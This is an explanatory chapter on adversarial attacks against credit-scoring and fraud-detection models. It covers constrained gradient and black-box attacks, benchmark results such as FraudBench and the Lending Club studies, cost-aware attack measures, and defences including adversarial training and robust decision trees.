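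A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Suppose it refuses 100 applicants, and would have earned €1,000 on each one who repaid and lost €8,000 on each one who defaulted. If 40 would have defaulted, lending to all 100 would have lost €260,000. If only 10 would have defaulted, it would have made a profit of €10,000. The lender's records are the same in both cases. To learn which is true, it would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default and accept the losses.

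False applications make this problem worse. Suppose 1,000 borrowers state an income of 50,000. 35 of the 700 who are telling the truth default, as do 90 of the 300 who are lying. The lender sees 125 defaults, a rate of 12.5%, which is above the 11% limit from the earlier example. A model retrained on these results may refuse everyone who states that income, although the honest applicants' default risk is only 5%. The lender would then get no new repayment data from them that could correct the mistake.

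### Do real fraudsters compute gradients?

Researchers who attack models often use a *gradient*, the rate at which the model's score changes with each feature. In the earlier loan formula, the score at a true income of 40 rises by 0.05 + 60/40², or 0.0875, for each extra thousand. An attacker who knew the formula would estimate that gaining the missing 0.5 takes about 5.7 thousand more. The exact answer is 6.1 thousand, because the rate falls as income rises. A sceptic could reasonably object that mortgage applicants don't do this, so lenders can ignore research on such attacks.

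The available evidence supports the first half of that objection. In the phishing study described earlier, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the attackers relied on simple image edits. The researchers also searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They couldn't rule out that the phishing attackers had used gradients, because proving how an attacker made a page would mean asking the attacker.

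Attackers who know the subject well can evade a model without knowing how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get them past seven detectors. One person beat every detector on every page in 12 days, using 608 queries. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but took 42 days, so counting queries alone would wrongly suggest that their attack took less effort.

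Later work has not found real attackers who use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder doing so. It regards simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the practical threat.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence, however. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine collections of AI incidents and found that most rely on press articles instead of reports from the organisations involved. A bank that lost money to such an attack might prefer to keep quiet. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 security incidents, many of which stemmed from neglect of standard security and privacy practices.

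Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that researchers often assume attackers can make more queries and see more training data than they can in practice, but that all six attack types they examined remain relevant. The point about queries applies strongly to loans, since an applicant can't send a lender 60,000 test applications, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did with emails. However, a loan officer with access to the software can try a dozen different income figures in an afternoon.

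The second half of the sceptic's objection doesn't follow from the first. If a small overstatement of income changes the decision, the lender has a problem whether the applicant discovered this by computing gradients, by guessing or from a broker. A lender can use gradients to find such weak points before applicants do, provided the test changes only what an applicant could change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) restricts its simulated attacks in this way, as the next section explains.

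A model that withstands tiny calculated changes may still fail against borrowers' and fraudsters' manipulations, which are often large. The average mortgage application in 2005 and 2006 overstated income by almost a fifth, and other borrowers have rented somebody else's credit history or had whole debts deleted from their own. A lender with a limited budget should therefore verify income and look for recently removed debts before paying for protection against tiny changes.

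Defenders can also make guessing harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook checks for automated behaviour, suspicious accounts and unusual activity before it examines the content of a post. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which check caught the attempt, and so doesn't know what to change. A lender can, more simply, keep every version of an application. An underwriter could then see that the same borrower had come back several times, each time with an income $500 higher.

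## How easily do credit models fail under a realistic attack?

Most methods for attacking classifiers come from research on images, where an attacker can alter any pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows. An attacker has much less freedom to alter a loan record. Early tests on financial data often left out these restrictions and produced records that no applicant could submit, so their success rates are a poor guide to a lender's risk. Newer tests build the restrictions into the attack, and some credit models still fail almost completely.

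### Why methods for images mislead

Attacks on images normally limit how much each pixel may change, so that a person looking at the picture notices nothing. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that such limits work poorly for tabular data. Changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field, but the lender would be right to see a riskier applicant. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, add that common measures of the distance between two records make sense only if every feature is a number on the same scale. The features of a credit record, such as age, income and type of job, are not.

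Treating every feature as a number also creates impossible categories. A model can't calculate with a word such as "Visa", so developers usually give each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for pixels changes all these columns and may produce a card that is 0.7 Visa and 0.3 Mastercard, which the model can score even though no such card exists.

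Some fields follow from others. For a loan repaid in equal monthly instalments,

instalment = amount × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

where *r* is the monthly interest rate and *t* is the number of months. Borrowing $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months costs $332.14 a month. A record with those terms and an instalment of $320 contradicts itself, and the lender's software can reject it before the model scores it. Other links are looser. No formula connects a person's income to their occupation, for example, but a very unlikely combination may still attract attention. Itzhakev and colleagues handle such links by training a separate model to predict what a dependent feature should be, given the features that influence it.

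A borrower also can't edit the credit bureau's file or the lender's own data. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used a set of Lending Club loans in their tests. They treated 19 features as beyond the applicant's control and identified 10 rules that connect features to each other.

### One step of a gradient attack

A gradient attack starts from a real record and repeats three operations:

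1. Calculate how the model's score would respond to a small change in each feature.
2. Move every feature a little in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong answer.
3. If a feature is now further from its original value than the limit allows, bring it back to the limit.

Researchers add two repairs to make this work on loan records. A *mask* cancels any movement in features that the applicant can't change. A *projection* then turns the altered record into a consistent one, for example by recalculating the instalment, or by setting the largest column of a category to 1 and the rest to 0. Each round becomes

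new record = project(limit(record + *m* × step))

where *m* is 1 for a feature the applicant can change and 0 for any other. The invented example below shows one round for the $10,000 loan, with the interest rate and the term unchanged.

| | Original | Unrestricted step | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $9,800 | $9,800 |
| Stated income | $50,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
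| Late payments on the credit file | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | $320.00 | $325.50 |

The unrestricted step produces a fraction of a late payment and an instalment that doesn't match the loan. Somebody could actually submit the repaired record. A real applicant doesn't have to work out the correct instalment, because the lender calculates it.

Simonetto and colleagues measured how much the projection adds to the attack. They took loans that had ended in default and tried to make five designs of neural network predict repayment, the error a dishonest applicant wants. One network correctly flagged 68.3% of these loans before the attack and 0.2% after it. Without the projection after each step, it still flagged 5.3%. Another network's rate fell from 67.4% to 6.3% with the projection and to 30.4% without it.

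The older gradient attacks that Simonetto and colleagues tried hardly worked on the Lending Club loans once the altered records had to be valid. One of them, the algorithm by Ballet, Renard and colleagues, had usually succeeded on other credit data but made almost no difference to any of the five networks here. A lender that tested its model only with that algorithm would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. An older search method, which generates many altered records and keeps the most promising ones without using gradients, worked much better. It cut the first network's figure from 68.3% to 0.8%, but took about 50 seconds, compared with about one second for the new gradient attack.

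Some networks held up better, including one that learns to rely on only some of the features. It fell from 66.4% to 55.5%, and adding the search method lowered it only to 53.6%. The gradient attack was white-box, so its results show the worst case rather than what an ordinary applicant would manage.

### 3.7 successful attacks or 2,832

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to find out how much a test's result depends on when researchers apply these restrictions. They used four public datasets: real card transactions, online card transactions, Lending Club loans and simulated card transactions. On each dataset they trained a small neural network, an XGBoost model (which combines many decision trees), and an ensemble that averaged the estimates of a neural network, XGBoost and a simpler statistical model.

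They ran the attacks under three protocols:

- **Unrestricted:** the attack may produce any record within the distance limit.
- **Filtered:** the researchers run the same attack, then discard the invalid records.
- **Built in:** the attack repairs each record after every step, with or without a mask.

The simulated applicant could change each numerical feature by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. In the Lending Club extract used by Niewzwaag and colleagues, income averages about $74,200 with a standard deviation of about $61,600, so a similar limit would let an applicant add about $6,200. Income on US mortgage applications in 2005 and 2006 was overstated by almost 20% on average. Overstating the average Lending Club income by that percentage would exceed twice the limit. However, the simulated applicant could change several other fields at the same time.

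The table gives the neural network's PR-AUC, the measure of ranking introduced earlier, on which higher is better.

| Dataset | No attack | Unrestricted | Projection built in | Projection and mask built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real card transactions | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | – |
| Online card transactions | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card transactions | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

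Zeng and colleagues could not build in restrictions for the real card transactions, because the dataset's publishers had replaced nearly all the original features with anonymous mixtures. The results for this dataset are also the least certain, because the test set contained only about ten frauds and the scores varied widely between runs.

The number of successful attacks is more informative than the PR-AUC. An attack succeeds if the altered record is valid and changes the model's decision. The figures are averages over three runs.

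| Dataset | Filtered | Projection built in | Projection and mask built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online card transactions | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Simulated card transactions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A lender that used the filtered protocol would find 3.7 successes among roughly 26,800 test loans and might conclude that its model was safe. But the same attack with the restrictions built in changed the decision on more than one loan in ten. The unrestricted attack changes the amount, the rate and the instalment separately, so the three almost never agree afterwards and the filter discards the record. The low success count therefore reflects the attack's failure to keep these values consistent rather than the model's resistance to manipulation.

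The mask produced more successes on loans, even though it gives the attacker fewer features to change, because it made every record valid. With the projection alone, 73% of the changed decisions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in total. The mask left this total almost the same. It probably kept the records valid by stopping the attack from altering linked entries in the credit file, such as the number of open accounts, which can't exceed the total number of accounts.

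These results overstate what real applicants could do. When a fifth of loans default, a random ranking has a PR-AUC of about 0.20, and the worst possible ranking, which rates every defaulter as less risky than every borrower who repaid, has about 0.11. The attack came very close to that worst case, which it could hardly have done without also making good borrowers look risky. No applicant would do that to their own application. Some of the 2,832 successes may also be good borrowers who were made to look risky.

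The other reason is that the mask let applicants change the loan amount and the term. Somebody who asks for $9,200 instead of $10,000 hasn't lied to the lender, and the smaller loan may really be safer. Niewzwaag and colleagues, who did not let applicants change either, found only a modest fall in ROC AUC, from about 0.90 to 0.86 or 0.87. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid.

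### Which features the model relies on

The mask cut attack success on online card transactions from 93.7 to 4.3, and the network's PR-AUC stayed close to its original level. On loans, the other of the two largest sets of results, it gave the network no protection. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. The loan model depended heavily on what applicants report, such as income, purpose and amount, while the card model relied mostly on internal data that a fraudster can't reach.

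The invented lender from the first section is an extreme case of overlap. Its formula used only income and the debt-to-income ratio, and a false income changed both. If the lender had scored applicants on their repayment history alone, a false income would have gained them nothing. A lender can roughly estimate its exposure without running an attack by checking how much its scores change when it removes the self-reported features.

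The figure of 4.3 is less reassuring than it looks, because the distance limit prevented the attack from changing any category, while a real fraudster can simply use another card. If a card's "Visa" column starts at 1 and may move by only 0.1, it can't fall below 0.9, and no other column can rise above 0.1, so the projection always restores "Visa".

### Do decision trees resist better?

The banks in the ECB's workshops score credit mainly with decision trees, and gradient attacks don't work on those. A tree might split applicants by whether their income is above $45,000. Its score stays the same as income rises towards that figure and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. The tree still isn't safe, because an applicant who earns $44,900 needs to add only a little over $100 to cross the threshold.

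Zeng and colleagues therefore attacked the tree models with Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that move the score in the attacker's favor. The table gives the PR-AUC under the unrestricted protocol, then after filtering.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost (trees) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real card transactions | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
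| Online card transactions | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Simulated card transactions | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On the loan data, the trees did best under the unrestricted attack. Square Attack changed about 290 of their decisions, compared with about 2,800 for each of the other two models. On online card transactions, the trees ranked last before filtering and first after it, so a bank could choose the best or the worst model depending on whether its test included filtering.

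Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocol can decide which model looks strongest. But the ranking after filtering may simply show which model works best when nobody is trying to fool it. The neural network's filtered score on online card transactions was 0.432, almost exactly its score without an attack.

HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions and not its scores, gave a much worse result for trees. It reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC on the real card transactions to 0.002, whereas Square Attack had left it at 0.774. Itzhakev and colleagues explain that attacks of this type begin with a large change and then shrink it, so the altered records may be further from the originals. Because HopSkipJump takes so long to compute, Zeng and colleagues ran it on only some of the datasets, and only once or twice on two of them.

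Both of these methods send the model many trial records, which a borrower usually can't do. Itzhakev and colleagues describe a black-box alternative that needs only one submission. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds a record that fools it, and submits that record to the lender, hoping it will fool the lender's model too. A fraudster with access to public loan data could try this, but someone applying for a single loan is unlikely to.

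Zeng and colleagues never built the restrictions into an attack on trees, so their results don't show how many valid records would fool the type of model that banks use most. They acknowledge that three runs may be too few for datasets in which fraud is very rare, and that their distance limit is a general stress test that ignores what each change would cost an attacker. They also want to see the benchmark repeated with stronger attacks and more datasets. (They tested several defences as well, of which adversarial training was the most successful for neural networks, as the next section explains.)

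Another limitation is that the Lending Club data contains only loans that the company accepted, as Simonetto and colleagues note. The tests can show whether an attack hides the risk of an accepted borrower, but they leave out refused applicants, who may have the strongest reason to manipulate an application.

### Rewording a loan description

Some lending platforms match borrowers with individual investors and let borrowers explain in their own words why they need the money. According to *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024), nobody formally verifies these descriptions, but they attract more bids from investors. They also help predict default. *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning* compared six neural network designs that read such text and found that most predicted default about equally well.

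Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, attacked credit models built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning the same could substantially change a model's output. This attack is easier than falsifying an income because the borrower doesn't have to lie and the lender has no document to check the wording against.

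Schwab and Kriebel found that these changes lead to mispriced loans, since a platform that misjudges a borrower's risk also sets the wrong interest rate. The lender from the earlier example pays 4% for its funds and loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, so it needs to charge 10.6% if the risk of default is 6%, but only 7.2% if the risk is 3%. If new wording makes a 6% risk look like 3%, the lender charges about $340 a year too little on a $10,000 loan. The lender can also overcharge an honest borrower because of an unlucky phrase.

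Schwab and Kriebel tested two remedies. The first, adversarial training, trains the model on reworded descriptions as well as the originals. It made the models more robust without making them worse at predicting default. The second, topic modelling, represents a description by its themes, such as medical bills or paying off other debts, instead of its exact words. Replacing one word with a synonym is unlikely to change the theme. They found that topic modelling gave a more stable picture of what borrowers had written and was easier to interpret.

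Topic modelling may reduce accuracy somewhat. In the comparison of neural networks that read borrowers' text, deep learning beat older approaches, including topic models, in almost all cases, although topic models still extracted substantial useful information. Schwab and Kriebel's economic analysis found that robust models reduced mispricing and left both lenders and borrowers better off. A lender would still have to weigh that benefit against any loss of accuracy on unmanipulated descriptions.

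### Measuring an attack in dollars

A distance limit treats two changes of the same size as equally difficult. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring attacks by what they cost and what they earn:

profit = gain from a successful attack − total cost of the changes

An attacker goes ahead only if the profit is worth the trouble. In one model of card fraud, the gain is the transaction amount. Disguising the device type costs $0.10, using an email address from another provider costs $0.20, and getting a different type of payment card costs $20. Getting a different card therefore makes sense for a $200 fraud but not for a $15 one. Switching the device and switching the card are the same size when measured by distance, since each changes one category to another, but switching the card costs 200 times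 as much.

One attack algorithm evaluates every permitted change to a single feature, makes the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeats this until the model's decision changes. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. In one test against a neural network trained on online card transactions, the attack earned an average of $125 per transaction and succeeded in nearly 100% of test cases.

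FraudBench's realistic attack, on data from the same source, succeeded only 4.3 times. The networks were different, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the two tests treated categories. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three features, all of them categories, and switch them completely. FraudBench's distance limit ruled out those changes. A test that allows only small changes can therefore miss an attack that is cheap and simple to carry out.

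Measuring cost also gives a more sensible account of rented credit histories. Kireev and colleagues assume that each rented account moves a credit score halfway to the maximum. If scores run from 0 to 1, the number of accounts needed to raise a score from *x* to *x*′ is

*n* = log₂((1 − *x*) / (1 − *x*′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one account, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. Kireev and colleagues price each account at $10,000. They present both this price and the formula for the number of accounts as illustrations, and neither comes from real transactions.

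The prices are the weakest part of the method. The card and phone prices come from illegal online markets, but others are guesses. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues assume that raising a stated income by $1 costs $1. That might be reasonable if the applicant has to produce real money or convincing documents, but the change costs almost nothing if the lender doesn't check the figure. They also count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which is right for a fraudster who will never repay but far too high for a borrower who exaggerates their income and intends to repay.

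A lender can use the method without knowing exact prices, as long as its estimates are no higher than what attackers really pay. If a model withstands every attack possible with $100 when a false document costs $50, it will also withstand an attacker with $100 who has to pay $80 for it.

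## Can a classifier be trained to resist manipulation?

A developer who can simulate an attack can train a classifier on the results. Lowd and Meek did this in 2005 by adding padded spam to their filters' training data, and both filters recovered. Researchers now call the method adversarial training. It works best when the simulated attacks resemble what attackers actually do.

### Preparing for the worst change

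Ordinary training looks for the model settings that give the smallest average loss on the training examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model's estimate gets further from the truth. Adversarial training also minimises an average loss, but it first lets a simulated attacker make each example as misleading as possible:

minimise over *θ*: average over all examples of [ the largest loss(*θ*, *x*′, *y*) for any *x*′ within the attacker's reach of *x* ]

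*θ* stands for the model's settings, *x* for the original record, *y* for the correct answer and *x*′ for the altered record. The part in brackets finds the change that does the most damage to a given model. The minimisation then finds the settings that make this damage as small as possible on average. The attacker's reach is the threat model in mathematical form. For a loan application, it might include any stated income up to 20% above the true one but no change to the credit bureau's record.

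Suppose two models assess a borrower who will default. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true outcome.

| | Estimated risk, true application | Loss | Estimated risk after the worst change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 0.51 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Model 2 | 55% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.69 |

Ordinary training prefers Model 1. Adversarial training prefers Model 2, which is slightly worse on the true application but much harder to mislead.

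For a neural network, finding the worst change usually takes too long. Developers instead run a gradient attack, like the one in the previous section, against the partly trained model. They add the altered records to the training data with the correct answers, train the model a little more, and repeat. Some save time by generating the altered records only once. Either way, the model learns to withstand the changes that the attack found, but the attack may have missed worse ones.

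### How a robust tree chooses its questions

Decision trees need another method, because they have no useful gradients. An ordinary algorithm grows a tree one question at a time, each time choosing the question that best separates the classes. One common measure of separation is the Gini impurity. For a group with *n*₀ benign and *n*₁ malicious cases, it is

*G* = 1 − (*n*₀ / (*n*₀ + *n*₁))² − (*n*₁ / (*n*₀ + *n*₁))²

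A group's impurity is the chance that two random draws from it give cases of different classes. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two classes. Each question splits the cases into two groups, and the algorithm picks the split with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the first general method for training trees to withstand attacks. The method scores each split after a simulated attacker has moved cases across the threshold. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) built on this idea with an algorithm called GROOT.

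Suppose a decision tree must separate 10 benign messages from 10 malicious ones and can choose between two splits. Split A separates them perfectly, but 4 of the malicious messages are close enough to the threshold that their senders could move them across it. Split B puts one benign message on the wrong side, but no message is close enough to cross.

| | Left group | Right group | Weighted impurity |
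|---|---|---|---|
| Split A, no attack | 10 benign | 10 malicious | 0 |
| Split A, attacked | 10 benign, 4 malicious | 6 malicious | 0.286 |
| Split B, attacked or not | 9 benign | 1 benign, 10 malicious | 0.091 |

In the attacked version of Split A, the left group has an impurity of 1 − (10/14)² − (4/14)² = 0.408. It holds 14 of the 20 messages and the right group is pure, so the weighted impurity is 0.408 × 14/20 = 0.286. An ordinary tree ignores the attack and chooses A, because 0 is lower than 0.091. A robust tree takes the attack into account and chooses B, because 0.091 is lower than 0.286, which means one certain error instead of four possible ones.

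If *k* malicious messages can cross, the impurity of Split A is *k* / (10 + *k*). With one crossing the two splits are equally good, and with two or more B is better. If all ten can cross, the impurity is 0.5, the same as before the split, so the split is useless. Applicants can manipulate a stated income just as freely if nobody checks it. A tree trained on the assumption that applicants can claim any income will ignore stated income, and the lender loses the information in the honest answers. If the lender verifies incomes, the tree can use them.

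GROOT lets a developer specify how far and in which direction an attacker can move each feature. A lender could assume, for example, that applicants will overstate their income but never understate it. The developer can also limit movement to the malicious cases. Earlier methods moved both classes, although the sender of a legitimate message doesn't want to look like a spammer. Another setting controls what share of attackers try to evade the classifier. If only two of the four spammers near Split A's threshold did so, Split A's impurity would be 2/12, or 0.167, and Split B would still be better.

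An older algorithm, TREANT, searched through every possible attack. Vos and Verwer instead derived a formula for the most damaging number of crossings, which made GROOT about 100 times faster than TREANT.

### Spam needed hardening, banknotes hardly did

Vos and Verwer compared these methods on fourteen public datasets, using small trees that apply at most four tests to each case. The simulated attacker knew the whole tree and could change every feature by up to 0.1. The table gives the accuracy under attack on four of the datasets.

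| Dataset | Ordinary tree | GROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.340 | 0.874 |
| Breast tumours | 0.341 | 0.926 |
| Banknotes | 0.930 | 0.943 |
| Blood donors | 0.769 | 0.769 |

About 39% of the messages in the spam collection are spam, so a filter that delivered everything would be right 61% of the time. The ordinary tree did much worse than that under attack. On the banknote data, the two trees differed by 0.013, which is less than either tree's standard deviation across rounds of testing (0.034 and 0.017).

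Hardening made no difference to the blood-donor results. Vos and Verwer explain that the useful features in that data separate cases by more than 0.1, so the attacker can't push a case across the threshold. The ordinary algorithm had already found splits like Split B. Whether a model needs hardening therefore depends on the data, and a developer can find out by attacking the ordinary model first.

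The datasets are a weak guide to real attacks. Vos and Verwer caution that the datasets were not designed for attack research, and say they used them to allow comparison with earlier work. Altering the four banknote features doesn't produce anything a forger could print. The simulated attacker also moved the legitimate cases towards the wrong answer. Since honest senders don't try to get their own mail blocked, the figure of 0.340 probably exaggerates what spammers alone could achieve.

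### From one tree to hundreds

Better algorithms are unlikely to improve much on these results for single trees. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) used general-purpose solvers to find the best possible robust trees and found that existing quick methods already came close.

Credit models usually combine many trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared eight ways of training such ensembles. On a dataset of online card transactions, attacks reduced the accuracy of an ordinary random forest (a set of trees that vote) from 0.77 to 0.10, but that of a forest of GROOT trees from 0.77 to 0.76. On a dataset of German borrowers, the ordinary forest scored 0.70 under attack and the GROOT forest 0.69.

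The German result may not be evidence of natural resistance, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers in that dataset were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would also have scored 0.70. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can become robust by predicting the more common class nearly every time. Manipulation cannot change the answer of a model that ignores its input, but such a model is useless to a lender.

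The attacks on the two datasets also differed greatly in size, with a limit of 0.06 for the German borrowers and 0.00015 for the card transactions. Gerlach and colleagues chose each limit so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. In their final comparison, however, the ordinary forest lost almost all of its accuracy on the card data. Evidently, two forests that a developer would consider equally good can differ greatly in how easy they are to fool.

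Hardening XGBoost has been less successful. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested it on cybersecurity data, using Square Attack to create altered examples equal in number to a quarter of the training set. Retraining on these examples lowered accuracy on unaltered data by only 0.001. Under attack, the retrained model was right 32% of the time when the attacker could change features by up to 0.167, and 7% of the time when the limit was 0.3. The unprotected model's accuracy had collapsed at both limits, so retraining helped, but a classifier that is wrong 93% of the time gives no practical protection.

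Attacking a model shows only whether those particular attacks succeed. A stronger method, called verification, proves that no change within a given limit would alter the decision on a particular case. For a single tree, a computer only has to check every endpoint that the attacker could reach. Verification is much harder for an ensemble, because the endpoints of hundreds of trees can combine in many ways. Gerlach and colleagues found that GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that the general problem is NP-complete, so exact checks can become too slow to be practical for large models. It describes an alternative called verifiable learning, which trains only restricted kinds of ensemble that a computer can check quickly.

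A lender could use verification to identify which approvals a plausible combination of false entries could have produced, then ask only those applicants for documents to check their figures.

### Hardened models for Lending Club loans

Niewzwaag and colleagues at the University of Twente tested adversarial training on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. They trained a logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability), an ordinary neural network and a transformer adapted to tables. The simulated applicants could change their income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances and the share of their credit limit in use, but not the interest rate, loan amount or term.

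The study used four attacks:

- FGSM, or the fast gradient sign method, moves each feature by a fixed amount in the direction that helps the attacker.
- PGD, or projected gradient descent, does the same in 40 smaller steps.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that takes a record across the decision threshold.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum without using gradients, and can also swap the loan's purpose or the applicant's postcode.

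The attacks lowered the unprotected models' ROC AUC only modestly, but they had a larger effect on the models' decisions. Of the borrowers who later defaulted, the transformer caught 76% with unaltered records but only 51% under DeepFool.

Niewzwaag and colleagues then trained new versions of each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered records. The table gives the transformer's ROC AUC for each combination of training and attack. It omits PGD because its results closely matched those of FGSM.

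| Altered records in training | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training the model against either FGSM or noise did nothing for its resistance to the other. Vos and Verwer describe a 2016 experiment in which hardening tree ensembles against attacks that change only a few features left them weaker against other kinds of attack. A lender that tests its hardened model only with the attack it used in training will therefore overestimate its protection. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture when the lender doesn't know what applicants will try.

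The noise is a questionable substitute for fraud because it made the models predict more defaults, the opposite of what a dishonest applicant wants. It resembles careless data entry more than manipulation.

Hardening seemed to reduce performance on unaltered applications very little, in line with what Schwab and Kriebel found for loan descriptions. Training against FGSM even raised the transformer's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6%, but it lowered the share of defaulters caught from 76% to 68%. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, the hardened model missed roughly 920 more defaulters and wrongly refused about 2,300 fewer good borrowers than the ordinary one. At the earlier costs of €8,000 for a bad loan and €1,000 for a lost good one, it would cost the lender about €5 million more. The lender could probably recover most of this by refusing applicants at a lower estimated risk, since the model's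 ROC AUC had hardly changed.

### When an attack makes a model look better

The 0.980 in the table is higher than any model's score without an attack. The transformer trained against FGSM detected 94% of defaulters who altered their applications and 68% of those who did not.

The cause is that the gradient attacks altered only defaulters' applications. Each model approved exactly the same share of good borrowers with and without the attacks. FGSM also moves each feature by a fixed amount. During training, this shift appeared only in defaulters' records, so the model could learn to treat the shift itself as a sign of default. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that this happened.

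The result therefore doesn't measure the worst case that adversarial training is supposed to minimise. An attacker can always leave the application unchanged, so the worst case can't be better for the lender than the result without an attack. A defaulter who understood the hardened model would submit a truthful application, because the hardened model catches those less often than the ordinary transformer does. In a sound test, researchers would design a new attack against each hardened model and discard any alteration that made the applicant look riskier.

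Real applicants also vary more than the simulated ones. They choose how much to exaggerate, and some who exaggerate still repay. If a model has learned that exaggeration always means default, it will refuse those borrowers too.

The results for DeepFool are more believable, because it makes the smallest change that fools the model, so its changes have no fixed size for the model to recognise. After training against it, the transformer caught 71% of defaulters under a DeepFool attack, compared with 51% for the ordinary version. Niewzwaag and colleagues think this training really strengthened the decision boundary. But when they repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, the neural network trained against DeepFool scored higher under that attack (0.756) than without it (0.697), so even small, tailored changes may leave a trace that a model can recognise.

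### Why FraudBench found larger losses

FraudBench's realistic attack did far more damage on Lending Club loans than the attacks in the Twente study. The size of the permitted changes doesn't explain the gap. FraudBench let an applicant add roughly $6,200 of income, while Niewzwaag and colleagues let each feature change by a tenth of its full range. If the highest income in their data was $250,000 after they removed extreme values, for example, an applicant could add about $25,000.

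The studies also differed in what the attacks could change, which probably matters more. In FraudBench, applicants could alter the loan amount and the term, and the attack seems to have made good borrowers look risky as well. In the Twente study, the amount and the term were fixed, and the gradient attacks did not change good borrowers' records.

The Twente data also made defaulters unusually easy to spot. The unattacked transformer caught 76% of them, and 54% of the applicants it flagged defaulted. FraudBench's network had a PR-AUC of 0.308 before any attack, which suggests its warnings were far less accurate. Some feature in the Twente data must have predicted default very well, and the gradient attacks can't have changed it much. It may have been postcode, since those attacks didn't change categorical features.

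The Prosper results support this explanation. The neural network's ROC AUC was only 0.698 before the attacks, and it fell to 0.588 under FGSM and 0.545 under DeepFool (0.5 is no better than chance). With less reliable information to use, the model was much easier to mislead. The small performance losses on Lending Club loans are therefore not a safe estimate for another lender.

### Clipping outliers and averaging models

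Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with two simpler defences on FraudBench's four datasets. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack. Where possible, the attack produced valid records and changed only what an attacker could control.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real card transactions | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
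| Online card transactions | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card transactions | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

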